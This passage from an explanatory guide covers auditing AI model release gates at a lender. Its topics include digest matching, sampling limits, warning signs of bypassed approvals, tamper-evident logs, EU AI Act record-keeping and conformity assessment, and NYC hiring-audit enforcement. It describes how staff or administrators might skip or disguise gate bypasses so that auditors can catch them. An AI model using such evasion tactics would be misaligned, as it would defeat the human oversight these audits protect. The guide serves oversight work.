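|---|---|---|---|
| May version | 1 May, 10:00 | 30 April, 15:20, same digest | Match |
| Version 1.4 | 3 June, 09:30 | None for this digest; the approval of 1 June was for version 1.3 | Exception |
| May version, restored | 4 June, 08:15 | 30 April, same digest, not withdrawn | Match |
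| Payslip prompt | 9 June, 09:10 | 9 June, 11:45, same digest | Exception: live before approval |
| Version 1.5, on 25 per cent of traffic | 12 June, 14:00 | 11 June, for up to 5 per cent | Exception: above the approved share |

Next he reruns some of the checks, including those that passed most narrowly. He retrieves the model and the test data by digest and recalculates, for example, the approval ratio for over-60s. The scoring model always gives the same applicant the same score, so he should get exactly the recorded 0.82. If he doesn't, the record, the script or one of the files is wrong. If the lender has deleted the files, he can't confirm the result and should report that.

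Some data must be deleted, such as the ethnicity data that Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows for bias tests, so nobody can rerun those tests two years later. A lender could have its validator repeat the test before the data are deleted and sign the totals for each group.

The auditor interviews the approver without her managers present. He can show her an old evidence page with the decision removed, ask what she would look at first, and compare her answer with the reasons she wrote at the time. He should also ask when she last refused a release and what happened afterwards. Her results on planted faults are better evidence of her skill than her interview answers. The auditor can also ask developers how they would get an urgent fix live on a Friday evening, which may reveal a release route that isn't logged.

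Finally, he traces the overrides. He starts from the platform's record of bypassed rules, because an administrator who avoided the gate may not have filled in the lender's override form. For each bypass, he checks which version is running now and whether staff followed the override rules, including the later review.

### How much a sample can show

Matching by hand is slow. At half an hour each, the lender's 312 changes would take 156 hours, so auditors often test a random sample. If a sample of n changes contains no exceptions, the highest exception rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

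highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An exception is a change that went live without the required approval or automated pass. If an auditor checks a random sample of 25 changes and finds no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a sample of 60, the upper limit is about 5 per cent.

| Changes tested | Highest plausible rate after no exceptions | Highest plausible rate after one exception | Chance of finding at least one of three bypasses among the 312 |
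|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 47% |
| All 312 | None occurred | Exactly one occurred | 100%, if the list is complete |

The limits are slightly lower when the total is as small as 312 changes, but a sample of 25 with no bypasses is still consistent with as many as 33 changes having skipped the gate. This is weak assurance, because a single bypass could release a model that scores 16,700 people in a month.

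The formula applies only to random samples. An auditor who picks changes made the night before a deadline will probably find more exceptions, but can't use them to estimate the exception rate for the whole year. Auditors can use both kinds of sample as long as they report the results separately.

A script can match all 312 changes in seconds and would find all three bypasses. It can still be wrong, for instance if it compares only version numbers and not digests, so the auditor should test whether it flags a few false records. It also can't determine whether the approver read the evidence. Automating the matching leaves the auditor time to check that the list is complete and to review the 22 changes that a person approved. At half an hour each, he can read all 22 files in 11 hours, so he doesn't need to sample.

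### Warning signs

Several patterns suggest that a gate has become a formality or that someone has avoided it. Most have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should treat them as reasons to ask questions.

| Sign | How it appears in the records | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after deployment | The approver signed after a server first loaded that digest | The two clocks differ by a few seconds, or a valid override covers the gap |
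| Self-approval | The approver also submitted the change, or instructed the AI agent that did | Several people share one account, which is a fault in itself |
| Decision within seconds | The approver signed nine seconds after opening the evidence page | She had read a copy in a meeting |
| No refusals | No request ended as "refused", "withdrawn" or "approved after repairs" | There were few requests, and the automated checks had removed the bad ones |
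| Limit edited before a pass | The same model failed under one set of rules and passed under another | The validator had agreed the new limit before the first test, but an engineer loaded it late |
| Override never closed | The expiry date has passed, nobody has reviewed the change, and it is still live | The approver later approved the version normally, and nobody updated the override |

A lack of refusals means much less at a small lender than at a large bank. Suppose 5 per cent of the changes that reach the lender's approver are bad, and she stops 60 per cent of those. She then refuses 3 per cent of all changes (ignoring good ones that she refuses by mistake), and the chance of a year without a refusal is:

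0.97²² = 51 per cent

So a year without refusals is unremarkable. Over five years, or 110 changes, the chance of no refusals falls to 3.5 per cent, and an auditor who finds none should want an explanation.

Staff can also learn to avoid the signs that auditors look for. Review times are most useful when nobody has a target for them, because approvers who know they are being timed can leave the page open over lunch before signing.

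A limit edited after a failed test is probably the easiest sign to miss, because the final record shows a normal pass. The auditor can find it only if the pipeline kept the failed result and a digest of the rules used for every test. Many teams probably have neither, since the open-source projects that Foalem and colleagues examined rarely logged fairness results.

### What to keep, and for how long

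The EU AI Act treats a system's logs and its documentation separately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and follow its operation. For remote biometric identification, they must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match.

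Credit scoring has no such list. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The paper suggests connecting the logs to the pipeline, so that a unique run number links each model to the data and steps that produced it. For each application, the lender could record the time, the model's digest, the inputs, the score, the cut-off, the decision and any change by an underwriter. At five kilobytes per application, a year of these records would take up about a gigabyte.

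Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, and under the Future of Life Institute's text the period must also suit the system's purpose. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records they hold under financial-services law. Six months would be too short for the lender. A borrower approved in June may default the following May, after the lender had deleted the record of why the model approved the loan. An annual audit would also be missing logs for half the year.

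Article 18 requires the provider to keep documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Mishcon de Reya lists the contents: the technical documentation, the documentation on the quality management system, the EU declaration of conformity (the provider's signed statement that the system complies), and any decisions or approved changes from an outside assessor. On a literal reading, the ten years run from the system's first use. If the lender put its system into service in January 2028, it could discard the file on a version from December 2037 after a month. Counting ten years from the release of each version would be safer.

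None of these articles names approvals as a separate kind of record. But Annex IV of the Act includes test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and an approval is good evidence that the quality management system works. A reasonable schedule for the lender would be:

| Record | Minimum under the Act | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log of individual decisions | Six months, or the period in financial-services law | At least until the loans' outcomes are known |
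| Technical and quality documentation | Ten years | A complete file for every version |
| Approvals, refusals, overrides and edits to limits | Ten years where they form part of that documentation | Ten years for all of them, with digests and times |
| Model files and test data | No separate period | At least until the auditor has had a chance to rerun the checks |

Data-protection law limits the last row, because test data about real applicants are personal data. The lender may have to remove names and addresses, or delete the data earlier, after which nobody can rerun the test.

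### Records that reveal tampering

An approval dated 11:45 for a prompt that went live at 09:10 is an exception, and someone might be tempted to change the time to 08:45. The lender can make such an edit visible by chaining the log entries:

digest of entry 40 = SHA-256(digest of entry 39 + contents of entry 40)

Each entry stores the digest of the previous entry. If someone changes the time in entry 40, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and a simple program will find the mismatch.

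An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later digest, or delete the last few entries. The lender can make such changes detectable by sending the latest digest to someone outside the team every day. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system, HyCoSS, that records a combined digest of a model's files on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. A daily email to the auditor would serve the same purpose for the lender, because the administrator can't edit the auditor's mailbox.

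Chaining doesn't help if an event never reached the log. It also makes deletion awkward, because removing an applicant's details breaks the chain. The lender can keep personal data in a separate store and put only a digest in the log, so it can later delete the data without breaking the chain.

Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among the ways to verify compliance, but class them as an organisational control rather than a test of the system. *Governance-as-Code* also requires logs to be indexed by article of the Act, linked to individual requests, consistently formatted, retained for long enough and easy to export.

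Indexing saves time when an assessor wants all the evidence on one article, such as Article 15. OSCAL, the NIST format that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used for their credit-scoring controls, has separate document types for the controls, how an organisation implements them, the assessment plan, the results and the list of unsolved problems. An auditor's program can trace a failed result back to the control and the legal duty behind it, without anyone copying figures between spreadsheets. Nirujan and colleagues also describe designs that store datasets, training runs, models and approvals as a network of linked records. The lender's auditor could search these records for every model version trained on data from the branch that sent monthly incomes by mistake.

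These formats make evidence easier to find and compare, but recording a figure in OSCAL does not make it correct. A lender with one model could start with a well-kept table and convert it when an assessor wants a different format.

### Continuous audit

An annual audit may find a bypass eleven months late. If version 1.4 went live without approval, it would score about 16,700 people before the next monthly version replaced it. A program that matched digests every day would find the bypass after about 550 people had been scored.

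The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published a specification for this kind of work, TS 104 008, which it announced on 29 January 2026, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). ETSI describes a method called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment, in which an organisation turns high-level requirements into criteria it can assess, collects evidence continuously and reports the results automatically.

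One requirement for the lender might be that only approved models score applicants. The criterion would be that every digest in the decision log has an earlier approval that the lender hasn't withdrawn. The pipeline would collect the digests and approvals every night, and the report would list any mismatch by morning. Other criteria could cover the declared accuracy of 78 per cent or the share of overrides that staff closed on time.

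TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. *Governance-as-Code* adds that the specification doesn't define which events in a language-model system, such as a new prompt, should trigger a reassessment. The lender would have to choose its own triggers.

Continuous audit can also undermine the auditor's independence. If the developers rely on his nightly program to catch bypasses, the program becomes one of the lender's controls, and at year-end he would be auditing his own work. The risk department should run the program, and the auditor should test whether it works and whether anyone acted on its reports.

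### Who carries out the audit

In a bank, internal audit is the first candidate to audit the gates. Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, internal audit generally doesn't repeat the validation. An auditor can still rerun three checks, because this tests whether the recorded results are true, while the validator judges whether 0.80 is the right minimum. The guidance discusses internal audit only for banks that include it in their model risk management, so it doesn't require a bank to audit its gates.

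The lender may carry out its own conformity assessment under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that providers use internal control, without an outside assessor, for systems in points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses. These points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

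According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider also verifies that its design, development and monitoring of the system are consistent with that documentation. This last check is close to an auditor's work, because if half the releases bypassed a documented approval gate, the provider's practice would not be consistent with the documentation. But the procedure does not require the people who verify this to be independent of the people who built the model.

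Other systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments:

- Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Where neither exists, they need a notified body.
- If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
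- Makers of products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. Under the July 2026 amendment it includes the quality management system too. A manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI as a safety component, if product law doesn't otherwise require one.

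A company that applies to a notified body must submit the documents for its quality management system and describe how it keeps that system effective. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of Annex VII, it must also declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to look for the most lenient one.

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the lender judges its own compliance. But a notified body would see the system only at long intervals and know less about lending than the lender does, and there may not be enough notified bodies to assess every hiring tool in Europe. The legislators left the question open by letting the Commission require outside assessment for systems in points 2 to 8, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

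Regulators can also review a system after the provider has assessed it. *Governance-as-Code* notes that providers that breach the high-risk duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office powers to enter business premises, copy records and question staff about them. Those powers cover systems built on a company's own general-purpose model and systems on the largest online platforms. They don't extend to financial institutions under national financial supervision, so a bank would normally answer to its usual supervisor. In either case, the lender's approver should be prepared to explain her June decision to an official who has the file.

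### What a certificate doesn't show

A company can also hire a certifier to audit its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year in between.

The certificate shows a customer that an outsider examined the company's policies, roles and records and found that they met the standard. This is useful because a company with no named approvers or risk assessments should fail. But the certifier examined the organisation, not the model, and may have checked only a dozen releases. Even if all twelve were clean, the overall exception rate could be as high as 22 per cent, so a certified lender could still have released version 1.4 without approval.

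A certificate covers only the work named in its scope statement. If a lender's certificate covers "development of fraud-detection models", its credit scoring was outside the audit. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system should ask for the scope statement, the date of the last audit, any problems the certifier found, and test results for the version it will use.

### Public audits and enforcement

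New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require audits of hiring algorithms. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose civil penalties.

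The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In his December 2025 report, he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

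Some of these potential violations might turn out to be lawful, but even if only half were real, the department would have caught about one in ten. The comparison was possible because a second team reviewed the same companies, and the lender's auditor does the same when he reruns a check. If he only counted completed reviews, he would learn only that they had taken place.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. An enforcer who starts from published audits can find a bad audit, but not an employer that never commissioned one. Sampling from approvals has the same problem on a smaller scale.

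Public bodies have similar gaps in their own use of AI. An April 2025 audit found that New York State agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI and had no specific procedures for testing its accuracy and fairness, according to Werner (2025), in *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) describes one agency that used software to identify people by their voices but had never tested its accuracy. Another agency told the auditors that it wasn't using AI, based on its own view of what counted as AI.

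An inventory should prevent that kind of answer, but only if everyone agrees on what belongs in it. News From The States reports that the state narrowed its reporting rule from "state entities" to "state agencies" without clarifying whether the rule covered bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority. City & State (2026) reported on an audit that noted that New York City relies on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the city's March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A record number could mean better reporting or more tools, and neither would show that the list is complete. The city could check the list against purchasing records, much as the lender's auditor checks deployments against the decision log.

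Private lenders have faced enforcement under older laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for unequal effects on different groups. One model used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models, adopt written policies and controls for them, and report to her office. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

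The alleged faults were mainly in design. If no gate required a test for unequal effects, every release could have been properly approved, and an auditor who checked only for missing signatures would have found no exceptions. The lender's auditor should therefore identify, for each of the model's inputs and each fixed rule around it, which check would have stopped it if it harmed a particular group.
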